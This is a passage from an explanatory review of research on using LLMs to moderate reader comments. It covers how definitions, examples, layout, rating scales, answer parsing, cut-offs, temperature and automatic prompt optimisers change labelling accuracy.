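For promises, an everyday idea, the full instructions improved agreement by only one point, whereas 21 examples improved it by 17. For levels of strategic thinking, a technical idea, the full instructions added more than 30 points. Asking GPT 5.4 to reason at length did not make up for missing instructions, and in the voting game it lowered agreement by 11.5 points. An insult is probably more like a promise. If so, the news site should use examples to show how rude is too rude, and explicit rules for anything specific to the site.

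With full instructions and examples, GPT 5.4 reached 82 to 88 percent agreement and the other models 68 to 87 percent. Agreement would probably be lower on reader comments. The study scored models only on messages that both human annotators had labelled the same way, which removes many of the hardest cases. Before this filtering, Krippendorff's alpha between the annotators on the promise task was only 0.48. The messages also came from games with fixed rules and a narrow vocabulary, and Çelebi and Penczynski call this a best case.

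All three of Bateni's models did best when the program picked the examples most similar to each sentence. But similar examples are unusually easy to find in HateCheck because its sentences share templates, while reader comments rarely repeat each other so closely. The nearest example in HateCheck may be the same sentence about a different group, with the right answer attached.

The site can instead write pairs that differ in one respect. "This plan is idiotic" (SAFE) and "Whoever wrote this plan is an idiot" (VIOLATION) use nearly the same words but have different targets. The pair in the site's first prompt, "This budget is a disgrace" and "You are too thick to read a budget", changes both the target and the vocabulary, so a model could flag comments because they contain "thick".

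*Case as Judge* proposes relying entirely on examples. Its system retrieves past cases that resemble a new post and decides by a vote among those that are similar enough. No LLM interprets the policy, so rewording it cannot change the result. To change a rule, the operator relabels the stored cases, which brings back some of the work that written policies were supposed to save.

### Layout, wording and role descriptions

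Palla and colleagues found that a prompt's presentation alone could affect accuracy. They worked with moderators from a music platform and used GPT-4o-mini to sort users' playlist requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and acceptable. The prompts contained similar information in different styles. Bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy version gave the lowest. Switching the policy from plain text to data formats such as XML or JSON also changed the results.

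Their most useful comparison is between a prompt with altered punctuation, which had an accuracy of 0.789, and a concise version, which had 0.790. The two did well and badly on different categories. Prompts with similar accuracy can still label many comments differently. On the news site's 200 comments, two prompts that are each 85 percent accurate would make 30 errors apiece. They could disagree on anywhere from no comments, if they make the same errors, to 60, if their errors don't overlap.

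An early study of Reddit seemed to show that the choice of prompt hardly matters. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5 the description and rules of individual subreddits and compared its decisions with those of their moderators. For three subreddits they also tried adding Reddit's site-wide etiquette or the sentence "Let's think step by step." Accuracy barely moved:

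| Subreddit | Basic prompt | With site-wide etiquette | With "step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/movies | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| r/IAmA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| r/askscience | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Results varied far more by community than by prompt. Kumar and colleagues suggest that moderation in expert communities such as r/askscience depends on knowledge the model didn't have, and neither addition to the prompt supplied that knowledge. The experiment shows only that two generic additions did little for one old model, not whether a clearer definition or better examples would have helped.

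Kumar and colleagues also suggest writing rules as prohibitions. Of the rules that forbid something, GPT-3.5 cited 87 percent at least once, compared with 77 percent of the rules that tell users what to do. But the two groups of rules covered different things, so someone would have to write the same rule both ways to test the advice.

In a stricter test of layout, Çelebi and Penczynski compared their standard layout with four others on three tasks, making 12 comparisons per model. With full instructions, layout had a significant effect in one comparison for GPT 5.4, one for its smaller version, and none for the two Qwen models. With one-line descriptions, the smallest model, Qwen 9B, did significantly better in four comparisons and significantly worse in two. When the prompt had no examples, translating the full instructions into another language and back, which changes the wording but keeps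 most of the meaning, changed every model's accuracy by less than one point.

This is good evidence that rewording a detailed prompt will not reliably raise accuracy, but weaker evidence that individual labels stay the same. The statistical test compares how many wrong answers a new layout corrects with how many correct answers it makes wrong. A layout that did each 40 times would show no effect, even though the decisions on 80 comments would change.

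*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that two recent models kept the same decision on 95 and 96 percent of randomly chosen posts as the policy in the prompt grew more detailed. But this figure, like accuracy, mostly reflects harmless posts. If 3 percent of posts break the rules, a new prompt could change the label on every one of them and still leave 97 percent of labels unchanged. The news site should count changed labels separately among the comments its moderators would remove.

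Role descriptions, such as "You are an experienced moderator", seem to matter little. In Çelebi and Penczynski's detailed prompts, an expert role alone never had a significant effect. Naming the setting, for example "a public goods game", did raise GPT 5.4's accuracy by about three points on two tasks, perhaps because it adds information about the texts. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested political personas on eight models. The personas moved the models' answers to a political questionnaire by several points and detectably affected the probability of a "hate speech" label, but no single feature of the prompt dominated that probability. For the news site, "These are reader comments under local news articles" is probably more useful than an expert role.

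The largest differences appear when people write a whole prompt from scratch. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) asked 15 researchers and 15 LLMs to write prompts, from the same guidelines, for judging whether a passage answers a search query. Twelve prompts from each group were usable. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average kappa with human labels was 0.27 for the researchers' prompts and 0.43 for the LLMs' prompts. Agreement also varied far more among the researchers' prompts, with a standard deviation of about 0.31 compared with 0.05.

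Some of that spread must come from wording, and some from the writers' different ideas of relevance. On a graded version of the task, an existing prompt called UMBRELA did well with all three judge models. Arabzadeh and Clarke suspect that it works because it divides relevance into narrower questions and leaves less to the model's interpretation. The news site could do the same by asking whether the comment refers to a person or group, and then whether the remark about them is demeaning.

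### Why the findings on sensitivity conflict

One explanation is that many studies used prompts that barely described the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared minimal prompts with instruction prompts, using ten versions of each. It tested six Llama models on sentiment, news topics and multiple-choice questions. For sentiment, a minimal prompt might be a film review followed by the word "Sentiment:", while an instruction prompt tells the model to determine the sentiment and lists the permitted labels.

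On the multiple-choice questions, the basic version of Llama-3.1 averaged 44 percent accuracy with minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 14 points between versions of the prompt. With instruction prompts, it averaged 57 percent, and the standard deviation fell to 0.6 points. The difference is partly due to how researchers read the model's answer. They often compare the probabilities of label words, such as "positive" and "negative", as the next word. After a minimal prompt, other words may be much more likely, and each label word may have a probability below one in a thousand. Slight changes in the prompt can then change which label has the higher probability.

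Instructions did not always help. The base Llama-3.2 model did worse on sentiment with instruction prompts (78 percent compared with 83), and its results varied more. Adding two labelled examples per category helped most reliably. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 model, it raised the average for minimal sentiment prompts from 85 to 95 percent and cut the deviation from 4 points to 0.4.

This explanation applies only partly to the news site, because the models were small, none of the tasks was moderation, and the site's first prompt already names the task and the labels. But a prompt can name both and still leave the category vague, as "Decide whether this comment is uncivil" does. Çelebi and Penczynski's results extend the explanation to vague categories, because layout mattered more when their prompts had only one-line descriptions. This suggests that the site can test a prompt by rewording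 it without changing its meaning. If many labels change, the prompt probably lacks information that the model needs.

Labels that stay the same under every rewording can still be wrong, because the model may be consistently applying a definition of "uncivil" that differs from the moderators'. The site should treat unstable labels as a warning, but it still needs human labels to check whether stable ones are right.

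### Defining the category before polishing the wording

Halterman and Keith argue that defining a category is separate from prompt engineering and has to come first. They divide labelling errors into two kinds. A conceptualisation error occurs when the written definition omits something important, so that even an expert who follows it exactly can give the wrong label. A scoring error occurs when the labeller misapplies a complete definition.

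The main example is "protest". Four well-known research codebooks differ on whether violent protests count, whether one person can hold a protest, and whether a protest can happen online. A report of angry youths smashing shop windows describes a protest under some of these definitions but not others. A better model cannot settle this, because the right answer depends on what the researcher wants to study.

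They distinguish three levels of definition, which the news site can apply to its own rule:

| Level | Version for the news site |
|---|---|
| The bare label | Is this comment an insult? |
| A dictionary definition | An insult is a demeaning remark about a person or a group of people. |
| A definition made for the purpose | An insult is a demeaning remark about a person or a group of people, including politicians and groups identified only by their opinions. Criticism of what someone did is not an insult. Neither is an insult quoted in order to object to it. |

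The site's first prompt gave only the dictionary definition. The longer version specifies how to judge cases that a model would otherwise decide from its general knowledge of the word.

To support the argument, Halterman and Keith simulated a study of how protests affect an outcome. In one version, the definition of a protest didn't exclude violent events, so the simulated experts labelled those as protests too. The estimated effect stayed wrong even as the simulated model's error rate fell from 20 percent to zero. A statistical correction based on the experts' labels didn't help, because those labels had the same flaw. The researchers built the flaw into the data, so the simulation illustrates how such an error spreads but can't show how common it is. The news site would have the same problem if its moderators labelled the 200 comments under a vague rule.

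Halterman and Keith acknowledge that a very long definition may lead the model to make more scoring errors, and that the meaning a model has learned for a word can sometimes override the definition in the prompt. They also assume that every text has one correct label once the definition is complete. The disputed Reddit decisions make that assumption doubtful for moderation, where careful people will disagree about some comments under any rule.

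Even so, the site can test its definition before it spends time on wording. Halterman and Keith suggest having two experts label the same texts independently, as when measuring the human ceiling, but using only the written definition. If they disagree often, the definition is still incomplete. The site can then check whether the model takes in the definition, using tests from their earlier *Codebook LLMs* (2024) that need no human labels. In one, the model receives a category's definition, copied from the prompt, and has to name the category. In another, the prompt lists the categories in a different order, which should not change any label. If the model fails either test, the site may benefit more from changing the model than from rewording the definition.

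## Choosing the output format, the cut-off and the decoding settings

Other parts of the configuration can change the model's labels even when the policy in the news site's prompt stays the same. The site should settle the output format and the settings before it revises the policy, because errors caused by a clumsy output instruction can look like the result of a badly written rule.

### Labels or scores

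The site prompts the model to answer with one of two words. It could instead prompt the model for a number, such as a rating from 0 to 100, and flag every comment rated above a chosen value. The site could then make moderation stricter or more lenient by changing that value, without editing the policy.

In *What's in a Prompt?*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) compared labels with scores in a factorial experiment, testing every combination of four prompt features. The prompt either defined the categories or didn't, asked for labels or scores, asked for an explanation or didn't, and came in a full or a concise version. This gave 16 prompts for each of three tasks, which concerned toxicity, replies to rumours and the framing of news headlines. The fourth task, the sentiment of film reviews, needed only eight because there were no definitions to add. The newest of the four models, GPT-4o,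 dates from May 2024. The others, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and the small open model Falcon7b, were available by June 2023.

Asking the models for scores reduced their accuracy and their compliance (the share of replies in the required form). A preprint of the experiment, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024), covers only the three older models but gives figures for each task. The toxicity data consisted of 3,480 social media comments, 595 of which crowd workers had labelled toxic.

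| Model | Accuracy on toxicity with labels | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 69% |
| PaLM2 | 85% | 79% |
| Falcon7b | 18% | 38% |

A program that called nothing toxic would have been right 83 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 did worse than that in both formats, and Falcon7b's accuracy with labels was about what it would get by calling every comment toxic. Falcon7b's improvement with scores probably means only that it flagged fewer comments. The drop for the other two models is better evidence against scores. More than 99 percent of those models' toxicity replies were compliant in either format, so unreadable replies can't explain the drop.

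But these prompts set a harder task than the single rating the news site needs. They required a probability for each label, and the probabilities had to add up to 1. On tasks with more labels, the models often gave every label the same score or gave scores that added up to more than 1.

### Rating scales

If the site asks for a rating, it has to choose a scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) measured the effect of this choice in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They tested ten current reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, on 521 short sentences that ranged from harmless to offensive. Another model had written the sentences, and fifteen people rated the toxicity of each one from 1 to 7. The ten models then rated the same sentences on four scales and with three prompts of increasing detail, which made 120 combinations of model, scale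 and prompt, or "designs". A similar test on sentiment had another 120 designs and used 501 sentences, with ten human ratings per sentence. The researchers converted every rating to the seven-point scale and compared each design's average with the human average.

Most designs came close to the human ratings. The average model and human ratings differed by 0.16 points for toxicity and 0.07 for sentiment, on which people also agreed more with one another. But in the worst case, changing only the scale moved a model's average toxicity rating by 0.93 points.

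| Scale for toxicity | Gap between model and human averages | Typical error on one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The scale centred on zero caused most of the shift in ratings. On this scale, a harmless sentence should get −3, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the models treated 0 as "neutral". A 0 converts to 4 on the seven-point scale, which is the midpoint. If a model gave 0 instead of −3 to three sentences in ten, its average would rise by 0.9 points. With the zero-centred scale excluded, the largest shift from changing scales was 0.29 points, and the average shift fell from 0.19 to 0.07.

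The centred scale also accounts for much of the benefit of detailed prompts. The shortest prompt had little more than a one-line instruction and the scale. The longest described each point on the scale and added scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and many examples. Going from the shortest to the longest narrowed the gap between the averages from 0.21 to 0.12 points. Without the centred scale, the gap narrowed from 0.14 to 0.11, so about two thirds of the gain came from reducing the extra error that this scale had caused. But changing the level of detail changed the typical error on individual sentences by 0.12 points with all four scales and by 0.10 without the centred one, so detail seems to affect how models place individual sentences on any scale.

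These results come from artificial sentences and a general definition of toxicity, and the researchers left out the most toxic sentences to protect the human raters. Even so, the news site should use a scale that starts at "no violation" and choose a new cut-off whenever it changes the scale. A comment that gets 3.8 on one scale and the equivalent of 4.2 on another falls on different sides of a cut-off of 4.

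The site also has to decide what its number measures. A rating can express how severe an insult is or how likely the comment is to break the policy. "You muppet" is certainly an insult, but a mild one. Confusing the two meanings can distort comparisons. Perspective gives the probability that people would see a comment as toxic, while the human raters judged how toxic each sentence was. On the toxicity sentences, Perspective's converted scores were 0.82 points below the human average, which makes it look much worse than the LLMs, but some of that gap probably comes from converting one quantity into the other.

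### Explanations and the order of the labels

An LLM writes its reply from left to right, and each word depends on those before it, so an explanation can affect the label only if it comes first. An explanation that comes after the label can only justify the label already given. It may still help a moderator spot an unclear phrase in the policy, but it isn't a reliable account of how the model reached its answer.

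The request for an explanation can change the label even when the label comes first, because the request is part of the prompt. In the preprint by Atreja and colleagues, the program that read the replies discarded everything after the word "explanation", so only a label before that word could be counted. Yet asking for an explanation raised the share of film reviews that GPT-3.5 labelled neutral from 20 to 54 percent, and its accuracy fell from 46 to 36 percent. On toxicity, GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed at 71 percent, but the share of comments that Falcon7b labelled toxic rose from 78 to 92 percent. In the published version, which includes GPT-4o, Atreja and colleagues again warn that asking for an explanation can greatly change the mix of labels.

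If the news site wants explanations for its moderators, it should request them in the prompt from the first run, because adding the request after the prompt is final would create a new, untested configuration.

The order of the labels matters too, because a model can favour an option for its position or letter. Li and colleagues found that reversing the labels shifted models' offensiveness ratings considerably. A newer experiment by Yue and Vance (2026), reported in *“You” Is Not Toxic*, suggests a smaller effect. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5 in three ways about 88,951 comments from Civil Comments, an archive of news-site comments that crowd workers have labelled for toxicity.

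| Answer format | Share flagged | Kappa with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels, from "very toxic" to "not toxic" | 22.5% | 0.26 |
| The same levels in reverse order | 20.1% | 0.28 |
| Yes or no | 20.6% | 0.29 |

The differences are modest, and order alone may not explain them. The reversed prompt also had new wording, and the yes-or-no prompt had a different definition of toxicity. Changing only the order of the labels, as Halterman and Keith suggest, would be a cleaner test.

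### How a program reads the reply

The site's program has to find the label in whatever text the model returns. Three simple rules can read the same reply differently:

| Model's reply | First label word | Last label word | Whole reply must be a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIOLATION | VIOLATION | VIOLATION | VIOLATION |
| Attacking a plan is not a VIOLATION, so SAFE | VIOLATION | SAFE | unreadable |
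| SAFE. A VIOLATION would need an insult to a person. | SAFE | VIOLATION | unreadable |

The second and third replies both mean SAFE, but no rule classifies both correctly. A case-insensitive search for "safe" would also match "unsafe". Single-letter answers can be misread too. Some of the programs that Yue and Vance used took the first standalone capital A, B, C or D as the answer, so a reply beginning "A rude remark" would count as option A, "very toxic".

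The two researchers prevented most such problems by limiting replies to five tokens. Only 0.012 percent of Haiku's replies were unreadable, compared with 0.08 percent for the larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet's share rose to 0.31 percent when the prompt also showed the comment being answered. Most of these replies had begun an explanation and hit the limit. A tight limit works when the reply should be only a label, but it will cut off a model that explains first.

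A common remedy for unreadable replies is to ask the model for JSON, for example {"label": "VIOLATION"}. Some services can enforce a template by blocking any word that would break it. Enforcement removes unreadable replies, but it can also turn a refusal or a confused answer into an ordinary-looking label.

Requesting a data format can affect the judgement itself. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) reports that asking for answers in XML had drastic effects on the labels, and that a single space at the end of the prompt could change an answer. The experiment covered 11 classification tasks, including toxicity, according to USC Viterbi's *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (2024), but the models it used are now old. In their review of earlier work, Vaugrante and Hagendorff describe a milder pattern, in which required formats tend to harm open-ended reasoning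 but leave classification unaffected or improve it. Their own experiment can't show whether the format affects current models' judgements, because every design had to return JSON.

### Sensitivity created by the parser

Some reported prompt sensitivity may come from rigid answer matching. In a preprint by Atreja and colleagues, the program that read the scores accepted only decimals between 0 and 1. It rejected a reply in which GPT-3.5 gave one label 90% and another 10%, although a person would have understood it. A prompt that leads a model to write "90%" instead of "0.9" will then look worse, even if the judgement is identical. In the same preprint, PaLM2 sometimes answered "negative" when the permitted labels were "somewhat negative" and "very negative". Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an experiment on reasoning models in which the method of extracting answers changed which model ranked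 best.

This objection explains some of the results, but not all of them. At least 98 percent of GPT-3.5's replies about film reviews were compliant with or without an explanation, yet the share of neutral labels more than doubled. Its lower accuracy with toxicity scores also came from readable replies.

Leaving out unreadable replies can also make accuracy figures misleading. Atreja and colleagues calculated accuracy from compliant replies only. For news headlines, adding definitions appeared to raise PaLM2's accuracy from 62 to 76 percent. But the share of compliant replies fell from 40 percent to less than 1 percent, so the higher figure is based on very few headlines.

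The news site could mislead itself in the same way. Suppose that eight of its 200 replies are unreadable. The effect on kappa depends on which comments they concern and what the program does with them:

| Unreadable replies | Program's rule | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.57 |
| Eight acceptable comments that the model judged correctly | Block the comment | 0.49 |
| The same eight | Leave them out of the comparison | 0.57 |
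| Four missed insults and four wrongful flags | Leave them out of the comparison | 0.66 |

The second row shows a false decline in agreement. The last row shows a false improvement, which could arise if the model writes long, hesitant replies about difficult comments. To catch both problems, the site should report the number of unreadable replies next to kappa, keep all 200 comments in the calculation, and inspect the failed replies before editing the policy.

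### Setting the cut-off

With some models, the operator can see the probability of each possible next word, so the site could use the probability of VIOLATION as its score instead of a rating. Choosing the more probable label is the same as using a cut-off of 0.5, which may not match the moderators' standards.

The Civil Comments experiment shows how far off a model's usual cut-off can be. Yue and Vance used 1.25 million comments from reply threads, each usually rated by four crowd raters. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic, and by that standard 7.6 percent were toxic. They compared each model's usual decisions with those it made at a cut-off chosen so that it flagged as many comments as the crowd did. They tested the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on all the comments, and used a sample of about 60,000 for Sonnet and for the ratings from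 0 to 100.

| Model and cut-off | Comments flagged | Toxic comments found | Acceptable comments flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, probability above 0.5 | 57.0% | 92% | 54% | 0.10 |
| Qwen, at the crowd's rate | 7.5% | 28% | 6% | 0.22 |
| Haiku, "toxic" or "very toxic" | 22.3% | 65% | 19% | 0.25 |
| Haiku, 0–100 rating at the crowd's rate | 7.5% | 37% | 5% | 0.31 |
| Sonnet, "toxic" or "very toxic" | 27.1% | 75% | 23% | 0.23 |
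| Sonnet, 0–100 rating at the crowd's rate | 7.5% | 38% | 5% | 0.33 |
| One crowd rater, against the others | 10.0% | 60% | 7% | 0.43 |

The two Qwen rows differ only in the cut-off. In 1,000 typical comments, 76 are toxic. With a cut-off of 0.5, Qwen finds 70 of them but also flags 500 acceptable comments. With the cut-off set to match the crowd's rate, it wrongly flags 54 comments but finds only 21 toxic ones. Kappa more than doubles, even though the model itself is unchanged and now misses most toxic comments. A site that removes flagged comments automatically might prefer the second setting. A site that sends them to a moderator might accept more wrongful flags in order to miss fewer violations, but 500 in every 1,000 comments would probably be too many.

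The Claude rows are less clear-cut because the rating prompt also used a different definition of toxicity, but they do show an advantage of ratings over labels. With four labels, no cut-off made Haiku flag comments at close to the crowd's rate. Counting "toxic" and "very toxic" flagged 22.3 percent of comments, while counting only "very toxic" flagged 0.9 percent and gave a kappa of 0.09. A 100-point rating allows cut-offs in between. This helps explain why ratings did better here than scores did in the Atreja experiment, where the models had to produce a full set of probabilities and nobody tuned a cut-off afterwards.

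Even with a better cut-off, these models did not reach the level of a single crowd rater or of Detoxify, an older and much smaller classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Detoxify reached a kappa of 0.50 when it flagged as many comments as the crowd, so it is possible to predict the crowd's judgements from the text better than the LLMs did. The prompts gave only a general definition of toxicity, and a more specific policy might have narrowed the gap.

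### What a cut-off cannot correct

Moving the cut-off changes how many comments the model flags, but not how it ranks them. If the model ranks a harmless comment above an insult, no cut-off can flag the insult and pass the harmless comment.

Yue and Vance found a large error of this kind in Haiku, which flagged 12 percent of acceptable comments that contained no form of "you" and 51 percent of those with at least four. A single crowd rater flagged 6 and 10 percent, respectively. Haiku flagged the comment "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but passed it when the researchers replaced "you" with "they". Making the same kind of change in 1,500 harmless replies from deep in discussion threads lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 28 to 20 percent, so the pronouns themselves caused some of the errors.

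Even when matched to the crowd's flagging rate, Haiku's ratings flagged acceptable comments with four or more forms of "you" five times as often as those with none. Adding an instruction that addressing someone is not toxic in itself left kappa at 0.25. For the news site, this bias would mean wrongly flagging readers who reply to each other politely. The site should compare wrongful flags on replies with those on other comments, because a single kappa for all 200 comments would not show the difference.

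### Separating a better prompt from a better cut-off

With the news site's first prompt, the model flags 50 comments, 30 of them correctly. Suppose the site asks the model for ratings and raises the cut-off until it flags 40 comments, the same number as the moderators. If 27 of those flags are correct, precision and recall are both 0.68, and kappa rises from 0.57 to 0.59 without any change to the policy.

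A revised policy can produce the same gain as moving the cut-off, just by making the model slightly stricter or more lenient. The site might then wrongly attribute the gain to a clearer rule. A fairer comparison sets the cut-off separately for each prompt so that the model flags the same number of comments with both, say 40. If more of the 40 flags are correct with the new prompt, it has improved how the model ranks the comments.

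Vaugrante and Hagendorff observed this kind of shift in strictness on another task. Ten models judged whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct, with the right answer supplied. Accuracy was almost the same with the shortest prompt (96.6 percent) as with the longest (96.0 percent). But the share of errors in which a model accepted a wrong answer fell from 81 to 52 percent, and the models rejected more correct answers.

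The human rate also has to come from the same kind of comments the model will score, but the news site's 20 percent comes from reported comments. If only 2 percent of all comments break the policy and the site flags the 20 percent with the highest scores, at least nine in ten flags will be wrong. The site should instead use a fixed score as its cut-off and check the result on a random sample of all comments.

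### Temperature and repeated runs

Language models normally pick each word at random, with likelier words having a better chance. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the choice favours likely words. If the model has only two possible labels and VIOLATION has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Here is the effect on a borderline comment and a clear insult:

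| Temperature | Chance of VIOLATION, borderline comment | Chance of VIOLATION, clear insult |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.997 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | above 0.999 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At a temperature of 1, two runs would give the borderline comment different labels 48 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely word, which makes the labels more consistent but no more accurate. If the moderators would keep the borderline comment, the model would be wrong every time at a temperature of 0, compared with 60 percent of the time at 1.

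Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical output. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result of a long sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions inside the model. The difference is usually harmless, but it can change which word the model picks when two are almost tied. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, doesn't prevent this. Running an open model on the site's own computers gives more control if the hardware, software and batches stay the same.

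In the Civil Comments experiment, Yue and Vance ran both models twice on the sample of about 60,000 comments, using the default temperature and identical settings. Haiku's decision changed on 2.4 percent of the comments and Sonnet's on 2.5 percent, while the share each model flagged stayed the same to one decimal place. Kappa between the two runs was 0.93 for Haiku and 0.94 for Sonnet.

At a rate of 2.4 percent, about five of the labels on the news site's 200 comments would change even if the prompt stayed the same. The number could be higher, because the site's sample contains more insults and probably more borderline comments. Before crediting a new prompt with five corrected labels, the site should run the old prompt twice and count how many labels differ.

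### Settings that remain in reasoning models

Some services don't let users change the temperature of a reasoning model. Users can still choose the output format and the maximum length of the reply, and many services offer a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model writes before answering. This reasoning is another source of variation, because two runs that differ in one early word can follow different arguments and end with different labels.

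Reasoning also makes the probability of the final label less useful as a score. The model's reasoning may already have determined the label, so the probability of VIOLATION will often be close to 1 even if another run would have ended with SAFE. To get a useful score, the site would have to ask the model for a rating or run it several times and count the labels.

More effort does not reliably improve the labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium effort on the exam questions and found accuracies of 96.4 and 96.5 percent. Changing the effort reversed an average of 2 percent of the verdicts, and 13.5 percent on the 47 most disputed answers, but neither effect was statistically significant. The task is a poor guide to moderation because the models had the correct answer in front of them and mostly needed to compare it with another. For most items, the researchers also treated the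 models' own majority verdict as the truth. They did not vary effort in the toxicity test.

There is less evidence from comments, but it is closer to the site's task. When Yue and Vance let Haiku reason at high effort before labelling the sample, it flagged 24.0 percent of comments instead of 22.2 percent, and kappa fell from 0.25 to 0.23. It also became more likely to flag comments deep in a thread, although the crowd did not find those comments more toxic. A result from one model and one prompt can't show that reasoning harms moderation in general, but it is a reason to test a higher setting before paying for it.

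If the site raises the reasoning effort, it may also have to raise the limit on reply length, because many services count the reasoning towards that limit. A model that reaches the limit before writing its label returns an unreadable reply.

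## Revising the prompt: errors fixed and errors caused

With the output format and settings held constant, the news site can start revising the policy in its prompt. Using the first prompt, the model got 30 of the 200 labels wrong. A revision aimed at those 30 can also change any of the 170 correct labels, so the site has to count both the errors the revision fixes and those it causes.

### Revising a policy by hand

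The refinement loop comes from an account OpenAI published in August 2023. Policy experts study where GPT-4's labels differ from their own, revise the policy, and repeat until they are satisfied with it. OpenAI said this cut the time for a round of policy changes from months to hours. Stopping when the experts are satisfied is a loose rule, because someone working through a list of old errors will notice the ones that disappear more easily than new ones elsewhere.

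Dave Willner, whom OpenAI thanked in that account, had led the company's trust and safety team. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, called the results "quite brittle" and said that models tended to "lose the plot" in long instructions. For example, if a hate speech policy didn't list the protected groups, a model might leave out gender or include hobbyists. They recommended defining each term once, splitting broad categories into small ones, and listing what a category excludes before what it includes.

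They also compare a policy to a series of sieves, in which content that fits one category never reaches the next. Moving a category up the document therefore pulls more borderline content into it. They suggest doing this for the categories that matter most, but it also takes content from the categories below, including some that belonged there. Their advice comes from experience with 2023 models, and they give no measurements.

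People without that experience find revision hard. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people who couldn't program to build filters for YouTube comments on gun control. Each participant labelled 100 comments as "keep" or "remove" according to their own taste. They then had 15 minutes to build a filter in each of three ways: labelling examples, writing keyword rules and writing prompts for GPT-4.

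Prompts worked best, with a final F1 0.11 higher than rules and 0.14 higher than labelled examples, mainly because they found more of the unwanted comments. But on average they reached 95 percent of their best F1 within five minutes. Recall kept rising a little longer, while precision levelled off early and did not improve after that.

Participants mostly added new categories of unwanted comments, which took less thought than narrowing the old ones. Adding categories catches more comments but doesn't reduce wrongful removals. Many participants also couldn't explain matters of degree to the model. One wanted to separate mild insults, such as calling someone a fool, from attacks that could do harm. Another wanted to remove threats but keep comments that merely contained "shoot" or "kill".

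Participants could not tell from some errors what to change in their prompts. One participant's filter removed "Jessica is the best". Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the model still let it through. Several participants ended up writing prompts that resembled keyword rules, and many added misjudged comments as examples. More time might have helped, but the early plateau suggests that they lacked a good way to find the next useful edit.

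### What a prompt optimiser does

A prompt optimiser searches for that edit automatically. Some optimisers leave the instructions unchanged and select labelled examples to add to the prompt. DSPy, a toolkit for building systems with language models, can try different sets of examples from a labelled pool and keep the set that gives the highest accuracy. Others have an LLM criticise the prompt and rewrite it.

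ProTeGi, which Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced, is an early optimiser of the second type. They tried it on Ethos, a collection of 997 online comments with hate speech labels, starting from the prompt "Is the following text hate speech?" Each round has five steps:

1. **Test.** GPT-3.5 labels a batch of comments with the current prompt, and the program collects the errors.
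2. **Criticise.** The program shows an LLM the prompt and four errors, and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. **Edit.** For each reason, the LLM writes a new prompt meant to solve the problem.
4. **Paraphrase.** The LLM rewords each new prompt twice, so one group of four errors produces 12 candidates.
5. **Select.** The program tests a random selection of the candidates and keeps the best four for the next round.

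Testing every candidate on every comment would be expensive, so the program uses small random samples and decides which candidate to test next. It picks the one with the highest value of

average score so far + c × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of tests so far, n is the amount of testing this candidate has had, and c sets the size of the bonus for little-tested candidates. A promising prompt gets more tests, but one that did badly on its first few comments can still get another chance.

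The critique can go wrong, as it did with one Ethos comment. The writer complains that a man in New Zealand faces at most 27 years in prison, and asks whether this is because Muslim lives don't matter. The human label is "not hate speech", but the model flagged it. According to the critique, the prompt wrongly assumed that hate speech is always explicit. Under the new prompt, the model had to decide whether the text "contain[s] language that targets a group of people" because of religion, gender or other characteristics, with no mention of sarcasm or of comments that defend a group. Pryzant and colleagues conclude that the LLM ignored the critique and redefined hate speech from its own knowledge.

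ProTeGi reached an average accuracy of 0.95 on Ethos over 12 trials, compared with 0.94 for a simpler optimiser that only paraphrased the prompt. The F1 score hardly changed from round to round, perhaps because the first prompt already suited the task. Across all four tasks, ProTeGi improved on the first prompt by an average of 15 percent, so the method can help when the first prompt is poor. Scores peaked after about three rounds.

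*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) later used the same method on Ethos and ended with similarly plain prompts, such as "Is this hate speech?", which is close to the handwritten "Does this input contain hate speech?" The similarity is partly due to the researchers' choice to optimise for a guarantee about performance on new data, which favours prompts that were likely from the start.

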